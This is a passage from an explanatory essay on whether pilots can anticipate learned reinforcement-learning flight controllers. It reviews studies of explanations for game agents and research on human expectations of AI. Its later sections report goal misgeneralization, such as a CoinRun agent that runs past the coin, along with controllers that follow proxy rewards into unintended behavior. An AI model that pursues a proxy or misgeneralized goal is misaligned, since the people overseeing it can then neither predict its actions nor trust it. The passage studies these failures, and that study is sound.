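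This would happen without any warning on the display, but continuity is not the cause. A continuous policy that stays fixed after training responds the same way whenever conditions are the same, so a pilot can learn it. An autopilot with modes could also adapt if engineers let it change its responses within each mode. Poor results with an adaptive controller would therefore be no reason to expect pilots to struggle with a fixed one.

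Test pilots' ratings also measure something other than anticipation. The usual Cooper-Harper scale combines how well the pilot can perform the task with how much effort it takes, and runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for an aircraft that the pilot will lose control of at some point in the task. A pilot could give a good rating to a controller whose behavior was hard to predict, as long as its surprises were small and easy to correct. Someone who watches an autopilot and rarely touches the controls doesn't get the chance to make these moment-by-moment corrections.

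### Hidden regions in a continuous policy

Calling a network continuous can suggest that it has nothing like modes inside it. Many networks do. Their basic unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). It stays at zero until its input x becomes positive and then rises in a straight line. A network built from such units is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. For an aircraft e feet below its target altitude, a very small one might command

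u = 1.75e − 0.95·max(0, e − 400) − 0.8·max(0, e − 1,400)

feet per minute. Below 400 feet, both of the last two terms are zero, and the command is 1.75e. From 400 to 1,400 feet, it rises by only 0.8 feet per minute for each extra foot, and beyond that it stays at 1,500. An engineer could call these pieces "final", "easing" and "full climb", and would then have three modes, each with one fixed rule.

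A pilot can anticipate the command without having names for these pieces, because the command doesn't jump where they meet. At 400 feet, both rules give 700 feet per minute. The invented mode-based controller's command doesn't jump either. It is 1,500 feet per minute on both sides of the capture point, where only the slope changes.

Larger networks have far more pieces. With five inputs and one layer of 20 ReLUs, the maximum number of regions is

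C(20,0) + C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) + C(20,4) + C(20,5) = 21,700

where C(20,k) is the number of ways of choosing k units out of 20. No pilot could learn 21,700 rules, but neighboring regions often give similar commands, so the pilot may need to know only the overall shape. Dividing that shape into a few named parts could make matters worse if the names led pilots to expect changes at the borders, as the false modes of a surrogate can.

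### Jumps where two action values cross

A network that chooses between separate actions can jump even when everything it calculates is smooth. Suppose that a learned controller compares the values of climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and leveling off, and that at airspeed v, in knots, these values are

Q(climb) = 4.0 + 0.02(v − 245)
Q(level off) = 4.0

The controller climbs at 250 knots, where climbing has a value of 4.1, and at 246 knots, where the value is 4.02. At 244 knots the value is 3.98, and the controller levels off. Slowing from 246 to 244 knots lowers the value of climbing by only 0.04 but changes the command from 1,500 feet per minute to zero. In gusty air, the airspeed could cross 245 knots several times a minute, and the command would flip each time.

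Engineers can stop the flipping by making the controller keep its present action until the alternative is better by at least 0.1. The controller will then climb until the airspeed falls below 240 knots, and won't start climbing again until the airspeed rises above 250. This gives the pilot a steadier ride, but at 245 knots the controller may be climbing or flying level, depending on what it did earlier. Even a pilot who reads every instrument correctly can't tell from the airspeed alone which to expect. In effect, the engineers have added a mode, which they could display to the pilot.

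Controllers with continuous outputs can come close to switching between modes. For example, a network might command 1500/(1 + exp(−2(v − 245))) feet per minute, where v is airspeed in knots. This function is smooth, but the command rises from 179 feet per minute at 244 knots to 1,321 at 246, which would look just like a switch to a pilot.

How steeply the command changes therefore matters more to a pilot than whether it is mathematically continuous. Engineers can measure steepness by finding how much a one-knot change in airspeed can alter the command, and doing the same for every other input. They can also penalize steep changes during training, but this may reduce performance somewhat, particularly where a sudden change is the right response, as it often is when another aircraft is in the way.

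### How to compare the two fairly

The studies of the 737 and A320 show what pilots get wrong about modes, but they don't include a learned controller for comparison. Studies of game agents test learned controllers but don't compare them with controllers that have modes. To answer the question, researchers would need to have pilots supervise both kinds of controller on the same task, such as climbing to a series of assigned altitudes and leveling off.

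They would also need to separate the effect of labels from the effect of the controller's behavior, which they could do with four groups of pilots. Two groups would supervise the mode-based controller, one with its labels and one without, and the other two would do the same with the learned controller. The learned controller's label might be "easing off", shown whenever it commands less than 90% of its full climb rate. In the invented climb, this label would appear about 1,180 feet below the target. If labels account for most of the advantage of modes, they should help with both controllers. If the advantage comes from short rules, pilots who have learned the rules should do well with the mode-based controller even when its labels are hidden.

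The two controllers would have to fly about equally well, or pilots might trust the better one more. All the pilots should get the same amount of training. The experimenters could stop the simulation at chosen moments and ask the pilots what the climb rate will be in ten seconds. Counting correct answers would favor the mode-based controller, because it spends much of the climb at a constant rate that anyone can predict. It would be better to measure how much more accurate each pilot's predictions are than a guess that the current rate will continue.

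Some of the questions should cover conditions that the pilots rarely met in training, since Javaux's account predicts that their mental models will fail there. The experimenters could also check whether pilots notice when something is wrong. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) used a simulator to test whether airline crews detect an autopilot in the wrong mode. A similar test could secretly feed the learned controller a false aircraft weight, so that it levels off too early or too late. Pilots should also be free to take over at any time, because disconnecting a healthy controller is an important failure to anticipate it.

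Experienced airline pilots have years of practice with modes, which could make the learned controller seem harder to understand in such a trial than it is. Student pilots who have never used an autopilot would give a fairer test of the controllers themselves. Airlines would need the results for both groups, because the first airline pilots to supervise a learned controller will almost certainly have trained on modes.

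## Do explanations help people predict the next action?

A learned controller could display reasons for its actions as well as a label. A pilot who saw why it had eased off one climb might better predict when it would do so again. Researchers have built such explanations for game agents trained by reinforcement learning, and some have tested whether they help people predict what the agent will do. A fair test compares people who see the explanations with people who watch the same agent without them, since people learn something from watching alone.

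### Reward bars and saliency maps

Reward decomposition splits a controller's expected reward into parts that mean something to a person. If engineers sort the rewards into types, such as comfort and progress, the controller can learn a separate expected value for each type. The parts add up to the overall value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

In an earlier example, climbing had a value of 4.1 and leveling off had a value of 4.0. Those totals might break down as follows.

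| Type of reward (invented) | Climb | Level off |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the target altitude | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Comfort | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| Distance from other traffic | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Climbing scores 2.5 higher than leveling off on progress and 2.1 lower on comfort, so slightly rougher air would shift the choice to leveling off. The totals alone show only that the choice was close. A display can draw each part of the total as a bar.

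A saliency map shows which inputs a value depends on. One way to make it is to change a single input, recalculate the value and record the size of the difference. If a 30% heavier aircraft lowers the value of climbing from 4.1 to 3.2, weight scores 0.9. If a 30% stronger headwind lowers it to 4.08, wind scores 0.02, and the map shows weight much more brightly. Because the map records only the size of the difference, the pilot can't tell from it whether extra weight makes a climb more or less likely.

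### Fourteen decisions by a game agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of participants had played similar strategy games for at least ten hours.

The participants watched an agent play a simple game. The agent's tank sat among four objects, a mix of enemy and friendly forts, tanks, towns and cities, and the agent had to attack one of them. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. After destroying an object, it moved to a new map with its remaining health. The round ended when its tank was destroyed.

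All participants saw the same 14 decisions. At each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, said why, and then saw what it did. One group saw only the agent's action, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. Because these explanations appeared after the prediction, they could help only with later decisions. The bars covered six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones, for each of four possible targets. That made 24 bars, each with its own five saliency maps.

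At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers checked the descriptions for four main facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies in preference to friends, and favors large, healthy targets. People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars seemed to help more than saliency maps. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

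Explanations had no such overall benefit for predictions. Accuracy depended heavily on the decision. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. One of these four used a map with only one enemy, and nearly everyone got it right. On the tenth and twelfth decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group scored above the 25% expected from random clicking. Nobody in the group that saw only reward bars got the tenth decision right.

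Most people also went wrong on the fourth decision, when the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city and attacked a fort instead. (The paper says that 77% were wrong, but also that only 19 people were right, which would make it 85%.)

Even 25% is a low standard. Someone who knew only that the agent attacks enemies when it can would be right half the time on a map with two enemies.

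No group's predictions got better as the session went on. People may still have improved, because everyone saw the decisions in the same order and two of the hardest came near the end. The researchers also note that 14 decisions may have been too few. The order can't explain why the groups with explanations did no better overall than the group without, since it was the same for all of them.

### When more explanation made prediction worse

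On the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, people who saw both explanations had the lowest accuracy and people who saw neither had the highest. On the sixth decision, one participant without explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another participant, who saw both explanations, tried to combine the agent's own health, each object's side and each object's health, and picked the wrong target.

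Some of this pattern could be luck. With 14 decisions and four equally good groups, each group would come last about 3.5 times on average. But the group with both explanations showed other signs of overload. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined, although they had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the two would predict. People who saw reward bars also found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The comparison is imperfect because the group with both explanations had up to four times as many saliency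 maps to look at as the group with saliency maps alone.

Anderson and colleagues found that many people who had seen reward bars made their predictions by trying to imagine the bars for each target and choosing the target with the best bars. People with bars alone did this on an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, whereas people with saliency maps alone imagined future maps on only one. Those with bars alone also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Imagining the bars is sensible, but it requires people to estimate numbers that the agent calculates with neural networks, and it can distract them from the game map in front of them.

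The method did seem to work for enemy tanks, which the agent attacked only when there was no other enemy to attack. None of the six reward types was for enemy tanks, so the bars may have made this easier to notice. The two groups with reward bars were the most accurate on all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, though most people still got two of the three wrong. The researchers concluded that it was unclear whether the bars helped prediction overall.

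### "Paranoia" left over from training

Reward bars did show people something that they could hardly have learned by watching. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly object if it had an alternative. Yet the bars often showed large expected penalties for damaging friends, even when the action was an attack on an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia" and trace it to the training method, SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. After each step in training, SARSA adjusts the expected value for each type of reward:

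Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·Q(s′, a′))

s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the agent takes there. α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and was 0.1. During training, the agent takes some actions at random to discover moves it would otherwise never try. The share of random actions fell from 90% at the start to 10% at the end. Because SARSA uses the action that the agent takes next, random or not, its estimates account for the reward lost to future random mistakes.

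Suppose the next map has one enemy and three friendly forts, and hitting a friend loses 100 points. If 10% of actions are random, the agent will hit a friend with probability 0.1 × 3/4 = 7.5%, so the expected penalty is 7.5 points, ignoring the discount γ. After training, the random actions stop and the true penalty is zero, but the estimate still includes the 7.5 points. Each extra map the agent survives to reach adds another false penalty, so surviving longer looks worse than it is. An update that used the best next action rather than the one the agent took would avoid this.

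Only eight of the 124 participants described the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. One of them wrote that the agent seemed afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. This is good evidence that an explanation can reveal a flaw in a policy, but about 60 people saw the bars and most of them missed it. The researchers did not test whether the eight who described the flaw predicted the agent's actions better.

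### Explanations that supply a missing fact

Explanations have improved prediction more clearly in simpler tasks. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), 81 people recruited online predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. One color of obstacle was dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. The researchers rigged the first of three grids so that everyone guessed wrong, then gave each group different feedback and tested them on the other two.

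An experiential explanation compares the agent's path with the one the person expected. To produce it, the researchers train an extra network for each source of reward alongside the agent, and each network estimates how strongly its source affects any given situation. The explanation might be that going down would pass close to the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up seems safer. Other groups saw a colored map of the agent's expected values, the average value of each path, or only the correct answer.

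Of the 21 people who saw experiential explanations, 18 predicted both remaining grids correctly, significantly more than the 11 of 20 who saw only the correct answer. Random guessing would get both grids right 25% of the time, so people had already learned something from observation alone. With the other two kinds of explanation, 12 of 19 and 14 of 21 people got both grids right, which was not significantly worse than with experiential explanations.

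Anyone who knows that blue is dangerous can work out both answers. People without explanations had to infer the danger, starting from one example. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sentence explanation can spare people from inferring a decisive fact. It is much less informative about a policy whose actions depend on many factors at once, like that of Anderson's agent.

### Causes and later actions

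Many decisions make sense only if you know what they lead to. Madumal and colleagues developed causal explanations, which trace an action through its effects to the agent's goals. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, training soldiers gives the agent a larger army, which helps it destroy enemy buildings. Their first study, with 120 people online, found that these explanations had a significant advantage over others, according to Anderson and colleagues.

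A distal explanation includes a later action that the current one makes possible, such as an attack that needs more soldiers first. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a test with 90 people recruited online. Each person watched agents in three scenarios built with StarCraft II, with causal explanations in one, distal explanations in another and no explanations in the third. In the two scenarios with explanations, they could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched four new clips per scenario and predicted the agent's next action by choosing from three possibilities or answering "I don't know".

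In a scenario about attacking an enemy base, people correctly predicted 38% of the agent's actions without explanations and 60% with distal explanations. In a rescue scenario, they predicted 62% and 80%. Both gains were statistically significant. With causal explanations, people predicted 50% or 53% in the attack scenario (the paper gives both figures) and 71% in the rescue scenario. The advantage of causal explanations over no explanation was doubtful. In the attack scenario, it was significant in a test that counted every answer separately (p = 0.019), but not in one that compared people's scores (p = 0.056). In the rescue scenario, it was not significant.

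The third scenario produced a much larger gain, from 46% to 81%, but participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent. Choosing a useful action as a teammate is a different skill from predicting the agent's own action, even if both require some understanding of its plan.

The researchers generated distal explanations partly from a small surrogate decision tree, with no more leaves than the agent had actions. This four-leaf tree predicted the attacking agent's actions 97% of the time in computer tests, whereas people who saw explanations derived from it predicted them 60% of the time. People might have done better if they had learned the tree itself, although the clips they saw may have shown harder moments than the computer tests did. The method also requires someone to draw a correct diagram of causes by hand, which the researchers admit may not be feasible for larger problems.

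### What would have changed the agent's action

A counterfactual explanation describes a different situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For the invented climb, the explanation could be that the controller would still be climbing at nearly its full rate if the target were 1,500 feet higher. Some methods look for the most similar situation that changes the action, but two situations can look alike and still be many steps apart. One of these methods sometimes produces situations that break the rules of the game.

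*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) instead proposes searching the agent's possible futures. The search favors situations that are only a few steps away, that the agent is likely to reach by following its own policy, and in which the agent will reliably take the other action. Gajcin and Dusparic compared their method with the older one in a small grid game, where an agent had to get a clear shot at a dragon by chopping through trees and walls or going around them.

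Participants studied two agents. For each agent, they saw ten situations, each with the agent's action and two counterfactuals, and then predicted its action in ten new situations without explanations. The 63 people who saw counterfactuals from the new method were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the 58 who saw the older kind (one-sided p = 0.0185).

Every group received counterfactuals, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than observation alone. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, but much of the gap between 17% and 76% may come from watching the agents.

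### Explaining a failure afterwards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed. Seventy people recruited online watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from made-up recipes. The researchers had tampered with the kitchen, for example by moving or blocking an object the robot needed.

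About half the participants also saw generated images of what the robot would have had to see to act correctly. A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action. The researchers trained a second model that does the reverse, inferring the earlier situation from an action and its outcome. This lets them start with the action the robot should have taken and generate a scene in which the robot would have taken it.

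Participants chose the affected object from four options and what had happened to it from another four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The researchers report that the images significantly improved people's understanding. But explaining a failure after watching it is easier in one respect than predicting, because the person already knows what the agent did. The skill could still help indirectly, since a pilot who learned that a controller had leveled off early because of a faulty weight reading could check the weight before the next climb.

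| Study | Participants | What they had to answer | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Which of four objects the agent would attack | 25% | No consistent gain over plain observation |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | 81 | Up or down, on two grids | 25% for both | Both right: 86% with experiential explanations, 55% without |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 90 | Which of three actions the agent would take | 33% | Attack: 60% with distal explanations, 38% without. Rescue: 80% and 62% |
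| Gajcin and Dusparic | 121 | The agent's next move or action on a grid | About 17% | 76% with new counterfactuals, 71% with older ones |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | What had caused a failure | 6% | Better with images; not a test of prediction |

### New situations, later days and no explanation on screen

An explanation is most useful to a pilot if it also helps in situations it didn't cover. The studies in the table tested people on new situations, but most of these closely resembled the old ones. Gajcin and Dusparic drew practice and test situations at random from the same set of 20, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues kept the same color dangerous throughout. In Anderson's study, the agent's odd choices among similar enemies broke the patterns people had picked up, and every kind of explanation failed on those choices.

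More encouragingly, people seem able to benefit from explanations they can no longer see. In the experiment with up-and-down choices, people answered before they saw the explanation for that grid, and in the dragon game they saw no explanations during the test. The gains in both experiments therefore came from something people remembered. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study of decision trees, by contrast, people could see the tree as they answered.

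Participants didn't have to remember the explanations for long. Practice and testing together took about ten minutes for the experiential explanations, about 50 for the distal ones and two hours for the reward bars and saliency maps. A pilot might need to recall an explanation months after a training course. Researchers could measure how much people forget by testing participants again a month later without a reminder. People may remember a fact like "blue is dangerous" because it is short, but they might forget it sooner if they were told it than if they worked it out themselves.

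The participants also had far more time than a pilot would. Some of Anderson's participants ran out of time even though they had eight minutes to choose among four targets. For a learned autopilot that can command any rate of climb, the display would need to replace reward bars with a curve for each type of reward across all possible rates. As with decision trees, pilots would probably do better to study such curves on the ground than to consult them in flight.

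### Why ratings can't stand in for prediction

Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them is much easier than testing their predictions, and some researchers expect satisfaction and accurate prediction to go together. Hoffman and colleagues, quoted by Anderson and colleagues, hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations lead to good mental models. The results for experiential explanations are only weak evidence for this. Of the people who found these explanations useful, 89% predicted both grids correctly, but they gave their opinions after seeing the correct answers. Those who had just been right twice had a reason to think well of the explanation, whether or not it had helped.

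In the dragon game, people rated the new counterfactuals as significantly more useful, detailed and complete than the older ones, but the higher ratings did not come with better performance. Participants then had to choose which of two agents would be better for keeping costs down and which for finishing quickly. One agent walked around walls to save money, and the other chopped through them to save time. People who had seen the new counterfactuals chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 59% for those who had seen the older ones.

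In the attack scenario, significantly more people gave top marks for sufficient detail to distal explanations (56%) than to causal explanations (40%). People's predictions were not significantly better with distal explanations.

Ratings measure how an explanation felt, and a plausible explanation can feel complete because listeners don't notice what it leaves out. Most pilots who watched the hypothetical climb would probably be satisfied with "It eases off early to keep the ride smooth," but that explanation is too vague to predict a rate. Asking them to predict the rate would expose the gap.

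Written descriptions are a stricter test than ratings, but they are only a loose guide to how well people predict, as Popowski et al. found for other algorithms. In Anderson's study, the group that saw both explanations wrote the best descriptions but predicted least accurately on three decisions. Among people who saw no explanations, those with experience of strategy games tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44) but predicted hardly any better than the rest (0.09).

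Predictions are most informative when people also say how sure they are, but Anderson and colleagues didn't ask for this, to save time. A pilot who doesn't know what the controller will do next will probably watch it closely, but one who is satisfied with an explanation and confidently expects the wrong action may look away.

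## When reading goals into a controller misleads

A pilot who predicts a learned controller's behavior from its goal can be confident and wrong. The pilot may assume the wrong goal, because the engineers rewarded something else or because the controller's behavior so far fits more than one goal. The learned policy may also pursue the intended goal only in conditions similar to those in training. Even a pilot who knows the goal may not foresee how the controller will pursue it.

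### Rewards that stand in for the real goal

Engineers can reward only what they can measure in training, so they often reward a proxy, a quantity that usually goes along with what they want. Suppose they want a comfortable ride, and they deduct one point for every 500 feet per minute by which the controller changes its commanded climb rate. This works well in a simulator with calm air, because only the controller's own commands disturb the passengers. Now suppose a real flight enters turbulence, with smooth air 2,000 feet higher. Climbing there at 1,000 feet per minute requires two 1,000-foot-per-minute changes, one to start the climb and one to end it, so the controller would lose four points by climbing and none by staying where it is. A pilot who has heard that the engineers trained the controller for comfort will expect it to climb, but it will stay in the turbulence.

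*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that a controller that pursues a proxy for the intended goal can perform well in training and still fail in new conditions.

Engineers also add shaping terms to speed up training. Some of these leave the best policy unchanged. For example, if Φ(s) scores how close situation s is to the goal, the controller can receive a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, because backing away from the goal cancels what it gained by approaching.

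A fixed penalty for each step can change the best policy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes, where reaching an object earned 1 point and every other move lost 0.1. A 20-move route to the object therefore scored 1 − 1.9 = −0.9. Wandering until the 200-move limit would have scored −20, so reaching the object was still better. But if there were an exit three moves away that ended the episode without a reward, leaving would score −0.3, which is better than taking the 20-move route. An observer who thought the agent's goal was only to reach the object would not expect it to leave. A controller's estimates can also contain penalties that no longer apply after training, as with the "paranoia" of Anderson's game agent.

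### Several goals that fit the same flights

Pilots who don't know the objective have to infer it, and even a complete record of the controller's behavior may not settle the matter. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make a given policy the best one. Take a controller that chooses action 1 in every situation, and let R list the reward for being in each situation. The policy is optimal for R if, for every other action a,

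(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under action 1 and action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the expected total reward from each situation if the controller keeps choosing action 1. The condition therefore requires that, from every situation, action 1 leads on average to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

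Any policy is optimal under a reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, because every action is then equally good. An observer who sees only the policy can't rule out these rewards, and many less trivial rewards usually fit the policy as well.

Much of this ambiguity doesn't matter to a pilot. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which action is best. The ambiguity matters when two goals fit everything the pilot has seen but lead to different behavior in new conditions. Suppose engineers train a controller over flat country at sea level, and it holds 3,000 feet. Its goal might be to stay 3,000 feet above sea level or 3,000 feet above the ground. Both goals predict the same commands on every training flight, so a pilot who starts out thinking them equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule will still think so after a thousand flights. Over a plateau 1,200 feet high, the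 first goal keeps the aircraft at 3,000 feet above sea level, only 1,800 above the ground, while the second takes it up to 4,200 feet above sea level.

A single flight over the plateau would settle the question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a more general result for problems with entropy regularization, which rewards a controller for keeping some randomness in its choices. An observer can identify the reward from optimal behavior in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, but even perfect information about optimal behavior in one environment with one discount factor isn't enough.

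### An agent that ran past the coin

The training algorithm has the same problem as the pilot. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the trained policy will pursue in other situations. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

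The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal. Someone who knew the true reward would have predicted its path wrongly. Dennett's intentional stance still works here for an observer who happens to assume that the agent's goal is to move right, because that observer would have predicted its path well.

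The agent's own estimates were no better a guide. In 950 images from the game, its critic (the network that estimates future reward) gave high values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A display of the critic's estimates would have suggested to an operator that the agent was about to stop.

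More varied training largely fixed the problem in this game. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

A success rate is a poor way to detect that a controller has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which could suggest that it was seeking the coin and the levels were hard. But a program that moved right while jumping and dropping at random ran into the coin in 55.50% of levels. The small difference could have come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

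Later work suggests that random variation in training isn't always enough. If the two goals require different behavior in only one training level in a thousand, a policy that earns no reward in that level loses about 0.1% of its average reward, and training may never correct this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead studies regret-based training, which looks for levels with a large gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. In simulated grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

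Brown and Young asked whether an agent's behavior in new conditions can be predicted from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, some with one target and others with two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but the agents mostly made them. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

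Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second didn't reward them. The order of the stages could also change the final preferences. An airline that retrains a controller for a new objective therefore can't assume the old one is gone. Brown and Young built a model that predicted these preferences fairly accurately from the training stages alone. Engineers could use such a model, but pilots hardly could.

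A pilot's guess about which feature a controller had learned to follow would be unreliable. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than color. In one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following color over shape. All these agents moved through games or mazes with a few discrete actions. The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen in a competent policy, but they don't indicate how often it would happen in a flight controller.

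### The right goal and a surprising action

A controller may pursue exactly the goal the pilot has in mind but look further ahead. Suppose that climbing now costs 5 points of fuel and then saves 1 point a minute for ten minutes. A pilot who thinks three minutes ahead sees a loss of 2 points and expects the aircraft to stay level. A controller with a discount γ of 0.99 per minute values the climb at

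−5 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰ = +4.5

and climbs. With γ = 0.8, the same sum comes to −1.4 and the controller stays level. The pilot therefore needs to know how far ahead the controller looks as well as what it rewards. The altitude-crossing advisories of ACAS X could puzzle pilots in a similar way.

The controller and the pilot may also weigh uncertainty differently. Suppose a detour always adds four minutes, while the direct route has a 10% chance of a 30-minute delay. The direct route's average delay is three minutes, so a controller that minimizes average delay takes it. A pilot who cares just as much about punctuality might choose the detour, accepting an extra minute on average to avoid the risk of a 30-minute delay.

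### What people expect of AI systems

People often fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine with what they know about themselves and other people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested this by asking 300 people to make nine economic choices and then predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. The table gives averages for four of the choices.

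| Choice | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100 (35% chance of tripling the bet) | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200 (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every case, people's average prediction was much closer to their own average choice than to the model's. The model bet less than they predicted on the first gamble and more on the second, so they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate its caution. Individuals also projected their own tastes, so those who bet heavily expected the model to do the same. People with more experience of such models predicted no more accurately, but they got no feedback during the experiment, so it did not test whether they would have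 learned from their mistakes.

People also tend to expect AI to be more competent and more consistent than humans. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how well another person or an AI system had done on each set. Without feedback, they expected an AI system to beat their own score by 3.0 points on average and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics. Those who saw the true scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then more slowly. After 16 sets, people paired with a high-scoring partner still estimated an AI's score about 0.6 points higher than a human's, although the researchers had chosen the two to perform alike.

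A failure changes people's expectations, but they may draw the wrong lesson from it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect AI to struggle with the problems that people find hard. On 414 mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. Participants nevertheless lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one. This reaction makes sense for a human student, whose mistakes on easy problems suggest low overall ability.

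Further practice corrected this only partly. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants who had worked with a named, humanlike AI chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those who had worked with a plain "black box". Designers might therefore avoid giving a learned controller a name and a voice.

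Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how people generalize from one of a language model's answers to another. They collected 18,972 judgments in which someone estimated the model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. A model of their judgments predicted that they would revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

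This way of generalizing can make a more capable system worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve the hardest problems will probably trust it with all three, and will be disappointed more often than with a model that can do only arithmetic. The researchers also compared eight language models with their estimate of people's expectations. GPT-4 matched those expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but it came last for users who demanded 99%, though only narrowly (0.379, compared with 0.392 for the best).

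The participants in all these studies judged language models that are now old, mostly by predicting whether an answer would be right. None had to predict a controller's next command. Pilots also get far more training on their aircraft than the participants got on the models. But the pattern could easily carry over to a controller that handles strong crosswinds better than light ones.

### Does stating the true objective help?

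Supporters of the goals view can reply that many of these errors come from guessing, and that engineers could tell operators the true objective and its trade-offs. Some evidence supports this. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) tested explanations that compare a planner's chosen plan with reasonable alternatives by showing what each would gain and lose on every objective. These explanations significantly improved people's ability to judge whether the planner's decisions were appropriate, and their confidence in their judgments.

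Such explanations should help with proxies if engineers state the reward they used, not just its purpose. Reading "one point for every 500 feet per minute of change" would have warned the pilot about the turbulence in a way that "trained for comfort" would not. Stating the discount and the attitude to risk should also prevent some surprises, though the pilot would still have to work out the consequences. In Huang's driving study, people who saw clips chosen to reveal a car's trade-offs tended to learn a fixed habit instead.

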